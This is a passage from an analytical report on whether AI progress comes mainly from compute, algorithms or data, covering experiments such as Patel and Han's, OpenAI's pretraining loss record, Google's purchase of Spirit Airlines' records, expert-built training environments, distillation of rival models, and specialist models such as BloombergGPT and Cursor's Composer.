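*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested the effect of scale by training old and new designs with increasing amounts of compute. The transformer's multiplier over the LSTM, the design language models commonly used before it, was 6.3 at 10^15 FLOPs and 26 with 30 times as much compute. Extending the curves to 10^23 FLOPs gives a combined multiplier of more than 20,000. Most of that comes from the switch to the transformer and from Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and text. The other methods tested added little and helped small and large runs about equally.

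A public method can widen the gap between two firms that both adopt it. Suppose one developer has 10^15 FLOPs and another has 30 times as many, and both replace the LSTM with the transformer. The switch has the same effect as keeping the LSTM and multiplying the first developer's compute by 6.3 and the second's by 26. The gap in effective compute therefore grows from 30-fold to about 124-fold. The paper concludes that algorithmic progress has helped developers with more compute more than it has helped smaller ones.

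The evidence comes from very small models, though. The largest runs used about 10^18 FLOPs, and those with LSTMs used under 10^17, so the figure of 20,000 depends on extending the curves by at least five orders of magnitude, to a scale at which nobody would train an LSTM. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks AI companies probably compare each new method with one from a few months earlier, at nearly the same scale, so scale would have little effect on their measurements.

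Researchers also disagree about how to model the effect. They usually assume that ability depends on algorithms multiplied by compute, so a developer with few chips can always make up for the shortage with better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large runs, and considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help a developer only up to a limit set by its compute. A developer at that limit would gain nothing by copying better methods. The truth is probably between the two, since DeepSeek gained a lot from better methods with about a tenth of OpenAI's training compute.

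### Millidge's argument for data

The other explanation is that researchers have been crediting algorithms with gains that came from better data. Epoch AI considers Beren Millidge's 2025 argument for this the best one. Millidge wrote that forecasters usually divide progress into compute and everything else, call everything else "algorithmic progress", and forget that the data changed too.

Millidge's main example was Alibaba's Qwen3, an open-weight model that has almost the same design as Meta's older open-weight model Llama 2 but performs far better. He thought the main difference was that Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam questions aimed at the skills that developers test. Llama 2 can probably still reproduce more obscure web content, such as old forum posts, but developers don't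 test for that. Millidge said he was arguing from experience in the field and had no detailed evidence to present.

Critics replied that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* had already explained most of the gain without data. Its methods give a multiplier of about 6,900 for 2012 to 2023, about a third of the earlier estimate of 22,000. Better data could account for the gap, but so could many small improvements that the paper didn't test. However, both figures are based on how well models predict a fixed set of texts. Exam questions in the training data would help a model a lot on exams but only a little in predicting Wikipedia, so such a study would miss much of what Millidge was describing.

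Another objection is that the paper tested only a handful of changes, while developers have adopted dozens. Muon, a newer training procedure, by itself roughly halves the compute needed. Critics also point to DeepMind's Gopher, which reached a given score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023 needed. DeepMind had not used synthetic data or distillation, so the critics attribute the difference to DeepMind's methods.

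But Gopher was also trained on about 20 times as much text from books as The Pile contains, the public collection used for the other two families. DeepMind may have had access to books that Google had scanned, in which case proprietary data could have contributed to the difference. We can't tell from this comparison whether the books or the methods were responsible, because both changed at once.

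### Patel and Han's experiment

Millidge suggested settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, published an experiment of this kind in September 2026.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a published recipe (a model's design and training settings) and a public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a fully open model. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is much larger and far more carefully filtered. Developers of recent collections may, for example, train a program to predict which pages will improve a model.

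Patel and Han trained combinations of recipes and collections with five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOPs. With a fixed budget, a bigger model can train on less text, so they tried different sizes at each budget and kept the best one. They couldn't compare the models by loss because the collections differ in difficulty, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests with mostly multiple-choice questions. They trained each model on their main curves at least three times with different random starting points.

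| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Multiplier at 10^19 FLOPs | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 12.0 | 1.51 times |
| Recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 times |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 times |

Better text cut the compute needed by a factor about three times as large as better recipes did. If the two gains were fully independent, changing both would have cut it by a factor of about 44. The actual factor, calculated from the annual rate, was about 15, only slightly more than for better text alone. Patel and Han found that adding one effect for the recipe and one for the text fitted the scores fairly well, which suggests that neither depends much on the other. Even so, it is unclear how much a developer that already had the 2025 text would gain from the 2025 recipe.

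The models in the experiment were tiny, and GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as much compute to train. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^19 FLOPs is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText already has more tokens than that, so the experiment tested the quality of the text but hardly tested the quantity.

Patel and Han think this scale makes recipes look less useful than they are. As models grow, chips run out of memory and training becomes unstable, because the signals used to update each parameter can become enormous or vanish. Much research on model design has gone into solving these problems, but the solutions show no benefit in small runs that don't have them. The chosen measure also leaves out improvements that make a finished model cheaper to run.

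Small-scale experiments may also exaggerate the value of careful filtering. A small model can't hold much, so its developer has to be selective about its training text, while a large model can learn from worse text. Frontier developers also train on far more text than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends, up to 100 times as much. If they filtered too strictly, they would have to repeat the same text dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger, messier collection.

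The ranking of datasets also depends on the tests. The Pile includes medical papers, computer code, court opinions and patents, but it did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han did not find this surprising, since OLMES tests everyday English. A company building a tool for patent lawyers might well rank the two the other way round. Patel and Han also had to estimate The Pile's multiplier by extending a curve, and could tune each recipe's settings only to a limited extent.

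The annual gain of 1.57 times that Patel and Han found is well below the roughly threefold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Patel and Han think this is partly because many improvements may help only in larger runs or when models handle longer texts. They also chose one recipe and one collection for each year, which may not have been the best available. They scored models on OLMES, whereas Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text.

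### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures come from much larger models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same material. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the losses would show competitors where the company stood, but wanted developers to agree on a common measure for safety limits. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability that a model gives the right next token therefore rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

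In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Under the scaling formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so with steady growth in compute, loss should fall more slowly each year. The decline sped up instead, so OpenAI must have increased its pretraining compute suddenly, improved its methods or text, or done several of these at once.

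gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no new source of progress. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime, and then used computing capacity that it had not been able to use before. If that is right, compute and methods each contributed to the jump, and the compute was no use until the methods worked.

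According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the years before the jump, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception because it was larger. The models still got much better during those years, so most of the improvement must have come from post-training and from teaching models to reason. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

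Other developers' models show the same thing to a lesser degree. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, newer ones scored higher, and their scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. This suggests that roughly half of recent progress among open-weight models (margin of error about a third to three-quarters) came from outside pretraining. Ivanov doesn't know whether the same holds for the closed models that lead the field. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released a similar loss curve for Anthropic and also noted that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

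The loss figures have other weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, which can alter the loss per token even if the model is no better. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The test set also comes from OpenAI's own codebase. A model pretrained on more code would probably predict it better without improving as much at everything else, so a change in the mix of data could look like general progress.

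This record therefore doesn't support an explanation based on compute alone. It doesn't isolate the effect of data either, because OpenAI did not publish the compute or text used for each point. Post-training also uses both compute and data. Developers spend large sums on human experts and practice tasks for that stage, but Patel and Han's experiment stops before it.

### Better text as know-how

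All the text in Patel and Han's experiment was public, so even if better text was worth more than better recipes, that doesn't suggest that proprietary data gives large firms their advantage. Most of the collections were selections from Common Crawl, and anyone could download them. Between 2019 and 2025, people mainly got better at selecting the useful pages.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this point to Patel in an interview before the results came out. He said progress from OpenWebText to FineWeb, a later public collection, is better described as an algorithmic improvement, because researchers can study it with some GPUs and don't need human experts to write anything. People had learned which text helps a model and had done a lot of tedious filtering work. He thought the growth of the web itself had mattered much less.

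Greenblatt's distinction changes what the twelvefold gain implies for competition, because filtering, though valuable and possibly rare, is easier to imitate than data that only one firm can collect. A rival with the same web pages and a good enough filter can rebuild another developer's clean text without ever seeing it, but it can't recreate the click data a search engine collects from its users.

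Filtering may help poorer developers more than richer ones. If Patel and Han are right that small models benefit most from carefully chosen text, better public collections narrow the gap between these developers, whereas the transformer widened it. Their warning about scale weakens their result as an explanation of frontier progress but makes it more encouraging for a startup training a small model.

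Developing a new filter still takes compute, because the only sure way to know whether it works is to train a model on the text it selects. A run of 10^19 FLOPs takes about seven hours on a single H100, so a student can test many ideas at that scale. A run of 10^23 FLOPs takes about 70,000 hours on one H100, or three days on a thousand. A laboratory with enough compute for many such runs can find out which filters still help large models, and it need not publish the answer. An advantage in compute can therefore produce an advantage in data quality. Patel and Han also report Greenblatt's view that AI systems could do much of this work, since they can change the text and measure the result. That would again favour whoever can run the most experiments.

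Greenblatt also thinks that, with today's better methods and text, a model trained with GPT-3's compute would be somewhat better than GPT-4, or about as good as the best model of three years ago. So a developer that still had the budget of a leading laboratory in 2020 could probably have caught up with the leaders of 2023, using knowledge that others mostly paid to discover, but it would still be far behind the leaders of 2026.

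Owning data could become more important if filtering can't improve much further. Developers can only select so much from a fixed stock of web pages, and Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can extend it. They also did not test text from new sources, such as books that nobody has put online or companies' internal code. A developer could use their design to do so by training the same recipe on public text alone and again with its private text added, at several compute budgets. The multiplier would show how much extra compute it would take to match the gain from the private text.

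## Can a rival buy or copy the data?

Few companies put their emails, contracts or source code on the public web, so AI developers have started to buy such records. They also pay experts to write training material, and some train their models on the output of a competitor's model. If a rival can get equivalent data in one of these ways for much less than equivalent chips would cost, owning the data does not protect a firm from competition.

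### Spirit Airlines' files

Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, stopped flying on 2 May 2026 and auctioned its business records that August. Google opened the bidding at $5 million, according to 快科技's *谷歌花1000万美元买下破产公司数据 聊天记录也能成为值钱资产* (2026). Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, bid $5.2 million and offered $7 million if it could have the raw files and remove the personal details itself. Google won with $10 million, and Mercor became the backup buyer with a last bid of $7.5 million.

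PPC Land (2026) went through the court filings, which list the contents in detail. These are some of the larger items.

| Records | Amount |
|---|---|
| Emails | 100 million, from 80,000 accounts |
| Microsoft Teams messages | 500 million |
| Software | 30 million lines of code, with 372,585 recorded changes |
| Requests to the IT department | 667,563 |
| Competitors' fares | 7.25 billion observations since January 2021 |
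| Flights operated | 763,391 since April 2023 |
| Invoices | 851,590 since January 2019 |

Google also bid for board presentations, litigation files and contracts showing each round of changes. The sale excluded 97.5 million customer profiles, the records of 50.2 million loyalty scheme members, and millions of recorded calls and chats with customer service. An AI system that answers travellers' questions would probably learn most from those calls and chats. Spirit kept the right to sell its customer list to hotel and travel companies.

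Google said the Spirit Airlines data could help improve its products and AI models, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*. Office work runs across several systems. For example, someone reports a fault in a ticket, colleagues discuss it in messages, and a programmer changes the code. Web pages describe such work but rarely record it from start to finish. The sale agreement therefore required the contractor that removes personal details to keep the links between records. Where those links survive, Google could train or test AI tools that piece together how a team handled a task, according to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*.

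The same links make it easier to identify who wrote what. Spirit's flight attendants objected that the privacy terms protected customers, while most of the material concerned employees (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). The original list included personnel files on more than 175,000 people, some from 1986. After 121 members of Congress also criticised the sale, Google agreed to leave out medical records, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identity documents (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

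A bankruptcy judge approved the sale on 17 November. Google cannot receive the files until the contractor certifies them, and an independent reviewer must first examine the contractor's assessment of the risk that someone could identify people in the files. No handover had been reported by early December.

The $10 million price was tiny by industry standards. It would pay for less than two hours of OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026, which works out at about $5.7 million an hour. One commenter quoted by PPC Land thought the files were worth three to five times as much, because Mercor could have resold them to several developers, but even $50 million would pay for only about nine hours.

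Google's purchase agreement bars Spirit from selling the same files to anyone else. But a rival can buy records of office work from other companies. 第一财经's *破产航司卖内部数据给谷歌“回血”，1000万美元交易触发隐私争议* (2026) describes a growing trade in the emails, chats and code of failed startups. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, handled nearly 100 such deals in a year, and sellers typically got between $10,000 and $100,000. Mercor also arranges for companies still in business to license their records to AI developers.

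Whether those records are a good substitute depends on the purpose. A developer that wants its model to follow a long email thread can probably use any large company's emails. One that wants to predict air fares would care a great deal that Spirit's booking data goes back to 2008. Google has not published any measurement of how much such files improve a model, so the low price could mean that the data is easy to replace, that buyers doubt its value, or that a bankrupt company had to sell quickly.

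Privacy law limits this market and also affects rivals that want Google's data. Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer, pointed out that Google tells courts and regulators it is almost impossible to anonymise its search data properly, while assuring Spirit's employees that a contractor can anonymise theirs.

### Paying experts

Developers also pay people to produce data that does not exist yet. Much of it goes into reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. An environment for programming might contain a program with a bug, the usual programming tools and a hidden set of tests. The model tries many times to fix the bug, and training makes the steps that led to passing the tests more likely. No such test can check a legal memo, so a lawyer lists the points that a good memo must cover, and the developer scores the model's attempts against the list.

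Job advertisements from Mercor and its competitor Surge AI give an idea of the work. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, mentions specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who write realistic securities filings, and management consultants who write model market research. He thinks that each skill needs at least hundreds of experts and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year.

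Mercor started as a recruitment company and used its lists of professionals to move into training data. Its revenue is running at more than $2 billion a year, according to 第一财经, and it may seek a valuation of $20 billion. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, which builds training environments for AI agents (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

The most expensive deal involved Mechanize, a San Francisco startup with about 35 people that builds training tasks for programming. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that Google was in talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Investors had valued Mechanize at $500 million earlier in the year. The talks covered hiring some of the staff and a non-exclusive licence to the technology, according to *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (鞭牛士, 2026). Google had completed the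 deal by 12 September, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (IT之家, 2026). Tamay Besiroglu, Mechanize's chief executive and one of the researchers who corrected Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling formula, had joined Google DeepMind in August.

At the reported price, Google paid about $43 million per employee. If the licence is non-exclusive, as planned, other developers could in principle use the same environments, so Google was probably paying mostly for people who know how to build more of them. Google had more chips than almost any other developer and an enormous private collection of its own code, but neither had given it the lead in AI programming tools.

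### Patel and Greenblatt on expert data

In August 2026, Patel and Ryan Greenblatt argued about how much of AI progress depends on this spending. Patel has a stake in the answer because he has invested in Mechanize.

Patel argued that since GPT-3.5 an industry worth tens of billions of dollars has turned expert judgement into examples and environments, and that this explains much of models' improvement at programming. He thought a developer in 2022 would have found it very difficult to make GPT-3.5 better at code without human experts. Greenblatt replied that skipping the last two doublings of expert-made data would not have made a huge difference. He thinks environments have improved since 2024 mainly because researchers learned which ones to build and AI models now do much of the building.

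When Patel cited the price of Mechanize as a sign of what expert data is worth, Greenblatt asked how developers divide their spending. He guessed that they spend ten to twenty times as much on compute as on data. Patel agreed that they spend most on compute, but said this was partly because compute is easier to scale up. He compared data to oil, which he said makes up 1.5% of GDP even though the economy would stop at once without it. Greenblatt answered that this undercut Patel's argument from Mechanize's price, since judged by spending, compute and staff look far more important than data.

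The oil comparison correctly shows that an input can be essential even when it takes a small share of spending. But it describes losing all the oil, while Greenblatt was talking about having less. In a later comment, he estimated that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on having experts label or write individual examples. His limit would not apply to research on making better data, such as the work on filtering web pages.

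He gave several reasons. Spending on experts is not growing very fast, and AI models are especially good at speeding up the production of data. Most labelling takes decent judgement, and the labeller need not know more than the model. Anthropic does not seem to hire many mathematicians or security specialists to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields. The Anthropic example is weaker evidence about work that a computer can't check, such as deciding whether a merger is a good idea.

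Patel and Greenblatt disagreed most about work that can't be checked. Patel doubted that a very good programmer model would know how to run Google or persuade a president, and compared it to a clever new graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran. Greenblatt thought a quick learner with some time to prepare would do a pretty good job. He argued that developers could train a model in a huge variety of environments that reward learning on the spot, and that it could then learn an engineer's job at a chip factory once it got there. He acknowledged that today's models do this only partly. In an hour a model may understand a large codebase as well as a person does after a few weeks, but then its understanding levels off, and someone who has worked on the code for two years still knows it better.

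Greenblatt suggested a test to settle part of the dispute. One team would train a model with the best current methods, web data and very few experts. Another would use the methods of 2024 and a great many experts. He expected the first model to do quite well. However, an existing strong model would do much of the work in place of the experts, and it might not be able to produce a model better than itself, which would complicate the test.

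Both views are somewhat encouraging for a rival. If Patel is right, it can buy the essential input from Mercor or hire the experts directly, since most of them will work for anyone who pays. If Greenblatt is right, it needs far less of their work than the leaders buy. But the rival still can't see the tasks a leader commissioned, and it would have to work out for itself which ones are worth having.

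### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation avoids some of that trouble because the rival trains on the output of the leader's model. In the strict form of the method, a developer trains a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next word. If the teacher gives Canberra 92% and Sydney 6% as the capital of Australia, the student learns the answer and something about common mistakes. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which a developer has for its own models and for open-weight ones.

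Customers of a closed model usually see only the text it produces. A rival can still send it many questions, keep the answers, and train on them as if experts had written them. Epoch AI notes that people also call this distillation, though inaccurately.

Some of the best public evidence on how well the method works comes from DeepSeek's R1. Researchers trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. R1 has 671 billion parameters, but the table lists only the 37 billion it uses for each token. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

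| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student model scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only about 70% as high on the other two tests. The smallest student did little better than guessing on GPQA, where each question has four possible answers.

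Epoch AI calculated that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts such a large gap because it suggests that distillation can raise a particular score without making the model better in general.

Two broader comparisons point to more modest savings. Olmo 3 beat the best other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation among other methods, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse, however, on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI judges that distillation shrinks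 a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

The method is also cheap. A developer needs only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. At Claude Opus 4.8's price of $25 per million output tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $2.5 million, a quarter of what Google paid for Spirit's files.

### Where copying falls short

A copied model may do well on short questions and still fail at long tasks. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, explains why. The student trains only on situations that the teacher got into. When it makes a mistake of its own, such as editing the wrong file, it faces a situation that the teacher's answers never covered. If the student departs from what the teacher would have done with probability ε at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at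 least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If an imitator departs from the behaviour it copies once in every thousand steps on average, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Unlike a model trained by trial and error, an imitator has not practised recovering from its own mistakes.

The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because a departure does no harm if the student finds another way to finish the task. A developer can also distil a model first and then train it further in the developer's own environments. Epoch AI thinks developers with less compute will have to do this anyway, in which case they would still have to pay for the environments and the compute to run them.

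Leading developers can make copying harder. They often hide a model's intermediate reasoning, which an imitator would most like to have, or show only a summary of it. They also slow down accounts that seem to be collecting answers automatically. They can keep their strongest models private or offer them only to selected customers, though they then give up sales.

### Why laggards catch up so quickly

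In his June 2026 essay, Patel argued that distillation explains why open-weight models trail closed ones by only four months, the lag Epoch AI had measured. A rival can distil a leader's data through the leader's public service, he wrote, but can't get its training settings or small design improvements that way. He reasoned that if those were the main source of progress, laggards would find it harder to catch up than they do.

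Patel sees reinforcement learning as also a way of producing data, since the model learns from its own successful attempts. The model must already have some chance of succeeding, which is why he thinks it needs so many expert examples at the start.

Rivals' quick progress is weaker evidence for the importance of data than it seems, because a student model copies what its teacher can do regardless of how the teacher learned it. A small laboratory could train a strong chess program on AlphaZero's published games, although AlphaZero itself learned without human games, using an enormous amount of compute. Rivals also catch up by reading published methods, hiring the leaders' researchers and benefiting from falling computing costs.

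The four-month figure also fits the compute view. Since a new model takes perhaps three months to train, a rival that starts copying on release day will always be a few months behind. The true lag may be longer than tests show if distilled models' scores overstate how well they do real work.

The idea that copies do well only on tests is hardest to reconcile with Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It came third on Artificial Analysis' overall index, after Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. On a test of long office projects that end in spreadsheets and presentations, only Fable 5 did better. Either Moonshot did a lot of its own reinforcement learning, or imitation works better on long tasks than the theory suggests.

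Customers have taken up these cheaper alternatives. By Taboga's estimate, the share of all tokens on OpenRouter processed by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in a week of January 2026 to 23% in a week of July. Use of these closed models still nearly tripled, because total token use grew almost eightfold. OpenRouter's users switch more easily than most customers, so the shift elsewhere was probably smaller.

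### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and some 16 million exchanges. It attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said they concentrated on reasoning, programming and using software tools. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later got its best results in the same areas. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained K3 on such data, and no court has ruled on the claims.

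Three US security agencies took up the complaint on 8 September, accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's report that month, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

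*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US in July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's estimate fits their view better, since a several-fold saving is large but explains only part of a tenfold gap.

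### What ten times the compute would cost

The cost of these routes can be compared with the cost of chips. Suppose a leader spends $50 billion a year on compute, as OpenAI committed to do in 2026, and a rival spends $5 billion. If Greenblatt is right that the ratio of compute spending to data spending is ten or twenty to one, the leader also spends $2.5–5 billion a year on data.

| What the rival could buy | Approximate cost | Main obstacle |
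|---|---|---|
| An archive like Spirit's | $10 million | Large companies rarely sell theirs, and privacy terms limit the contents |
| 100 billion tokens of a leading model's answers | $2.5 million | Blocked accounts, hidden reasoning and unreleased models |
| As much expert data as the leader buys | $2.5–5 billion a year | Needs compute before it is any use |
| As much compute as the leader has | $45 billion a year more | Raising the money, and for Chinese firms, US export controls |

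Matching the leader's spending on experts would cost the rival between half and all of its compute budget, so expert data is cheap only relative to the leader's budget. By Greenblatt's estimate, the rival could instead spend $100 million, or 2% of its compute budget, and lose less than a quarter of the pace of progress. If Patel is right, the rival could not save nearly as much without slowing further.

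Environments are also less useful to a firm with few chips. According to Patel, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, so a rival with the same tasks and a tenth of the compute would get a tenth of the practice. With distillation, the leader has already run the attempts and the rival collects the results. This makes distillation the most useful of these methods for a developer short of chips, so export controls give Chinese developers an extra reason to use it.

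A copied model still needs chips to run on. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

Every developer records what its own customers ask, correct and accept, and Taboga notes that a rival can't buy or easily reproduce those conversations. Distillation may recover part of what the leader's model learned from them. This is harder in search, because Europe's data-sharing rules forbid companies that receive Google's data to copy its results systematically, which would be the nearest thing to distilling a search engine.

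## What happened when data-rich firms competed with compute-rich ones?

Bloomberg, which sells news and market data to banks and investors, trained a language model in 2023 on financial documents its analysts had collected over forty years. Within months, researchers compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4, which had a far larger training budget but no special financial archive. Since then, companies with unusual data have competed with companies with a lot of compute several times. The companies also differed in methods, staff and timing, so none of the results isolates the effect of data or compute.

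### BloombergGPT against GPT-4

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters. The team combined 363 billion tokens of financial text from 2007 to 2022 with 345 billion tokens from public collections, and trained on 569 billion tokens of the mixture. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost at about $2.7 million.

Most of the financial text came from sources that rivals could also reach. Web pages Bloomberg had copied from financially relevant sites made up 82% of the financial text, and most of the company filings came from a public US government database. Bloomberg's own articles and analyses came to about 5 billion tokens, or 0.7% of all the training data. Bloomberg's advantage came mostly from years of choosing and cleaning good sources.

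The financial text seemed to help against other models of the time. BloombergGPT beat BLOOM, an open model with 3.5 times as many parameters, on all five of the public tests in the table below. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, then gave GPT-4 the same tests. They also collected results for much smaller models that other researchers had each trained for a single task. Scores are out of 100. The last row gives accuracy, and the others give F1 scores, which fall when a model misses right answers or gives wrong ones.

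| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is good or bad | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the mood towards a particular company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions that need calculation | 43 | 76 | 61 |

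GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tests. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better because it was larger. By Grogan's estimate of $60–100 million for GPT-4, OpenAI spent roughly 20 to 40 times as much on training as Bloomberg did. However, OpenAI had also post-trained GPT-4 with human feedback, and GPT-4's training data may have included some of the public test questions.

The small models did better than GPT-4 at sorting headlines and finding names. The best program at finding names was a much older and simpler kind than a language model. It scored 83 when researchers trained it on financial agreements like those in the test, and 17 when they used general text. For a narrow task, a modest number of examples of exactly the right kind helped more than either Bloomberg's archive or OpenAI's compute, and any company can pay people to label such examples.

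*FinGPT* also points out that markets change quickly, so a model trained on financial text goes out of date and is expensive to retrain. Bloomberg can avoid this by letting a model look up Bloomberg's records when a customer asks a question. The data then keeps its value, but the model can come from another company.

### Specialist data since 2025

The published scores in law and medicine mostly compare finished general-purpose models, not the same model trained with and without private records. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that Grok 4.7 scored 19.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 6.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.5% on a test of legal work from Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical reasoning, Fable 5.1 scored 62.1%, Sol 60.5% and Grok 56.7%. Cursor, which developed Grok 4.7 with SpaceXAI, credits the model's improvement to a larger base model and longer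 practice on tasks that take many hours. Both changes could raise a legal score without private legal records.

General models still leave plenty of room for specialists. GDP.pdf tests models on questions about 100 professional documents, and an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion set by experts. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, earned credit on 33.2% of the tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Companies are still trying to fill the gap. For example, Artificial Analysis reports that Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, released a finance-focused model in September 2026.

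Intercom's customer support model is one of the few cases with a measured gain from private records. It removed about 7% of the failures that the best general models left. A newer general model can quickly erase a gain of that size. Grok 4.7 came out about six weeks after Grok 4.6 and raised the score on HealthBench Professional from 48.5% to 56.7%. A specialist therefore has to retrain each new generation of general models on its private data to keep its advantage.

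### Cursor's Composer models

The programming tool Cursor originally depended on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sold competing tools at low flat rates (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026). Cursor wanted its own model but had far less compute than its suppliers, so it started from one that someone else had already trained.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team trained the model. They compared several open-weight models and chose Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. They continued its pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools Cursor's customers have. A Cursor employee said publicly that about a quarter of the pretraining came from Kimi and that Cursor did the rest.

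Customers influenced this training indirectly, because Cursor matched the mix of practice tasks to the most common uses of its product. The team also tested the value of the extra pretraining on a smaller model from Alibaba. They gave copies of it small, medium and large amounts of extra pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. Copies trained on more text also used more compute, so the test shows that specialised training helps, but not whether the text or the compute was responsible.

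The table gives Composer 2's results. CursorBench contains tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers, and the other two tests are public.
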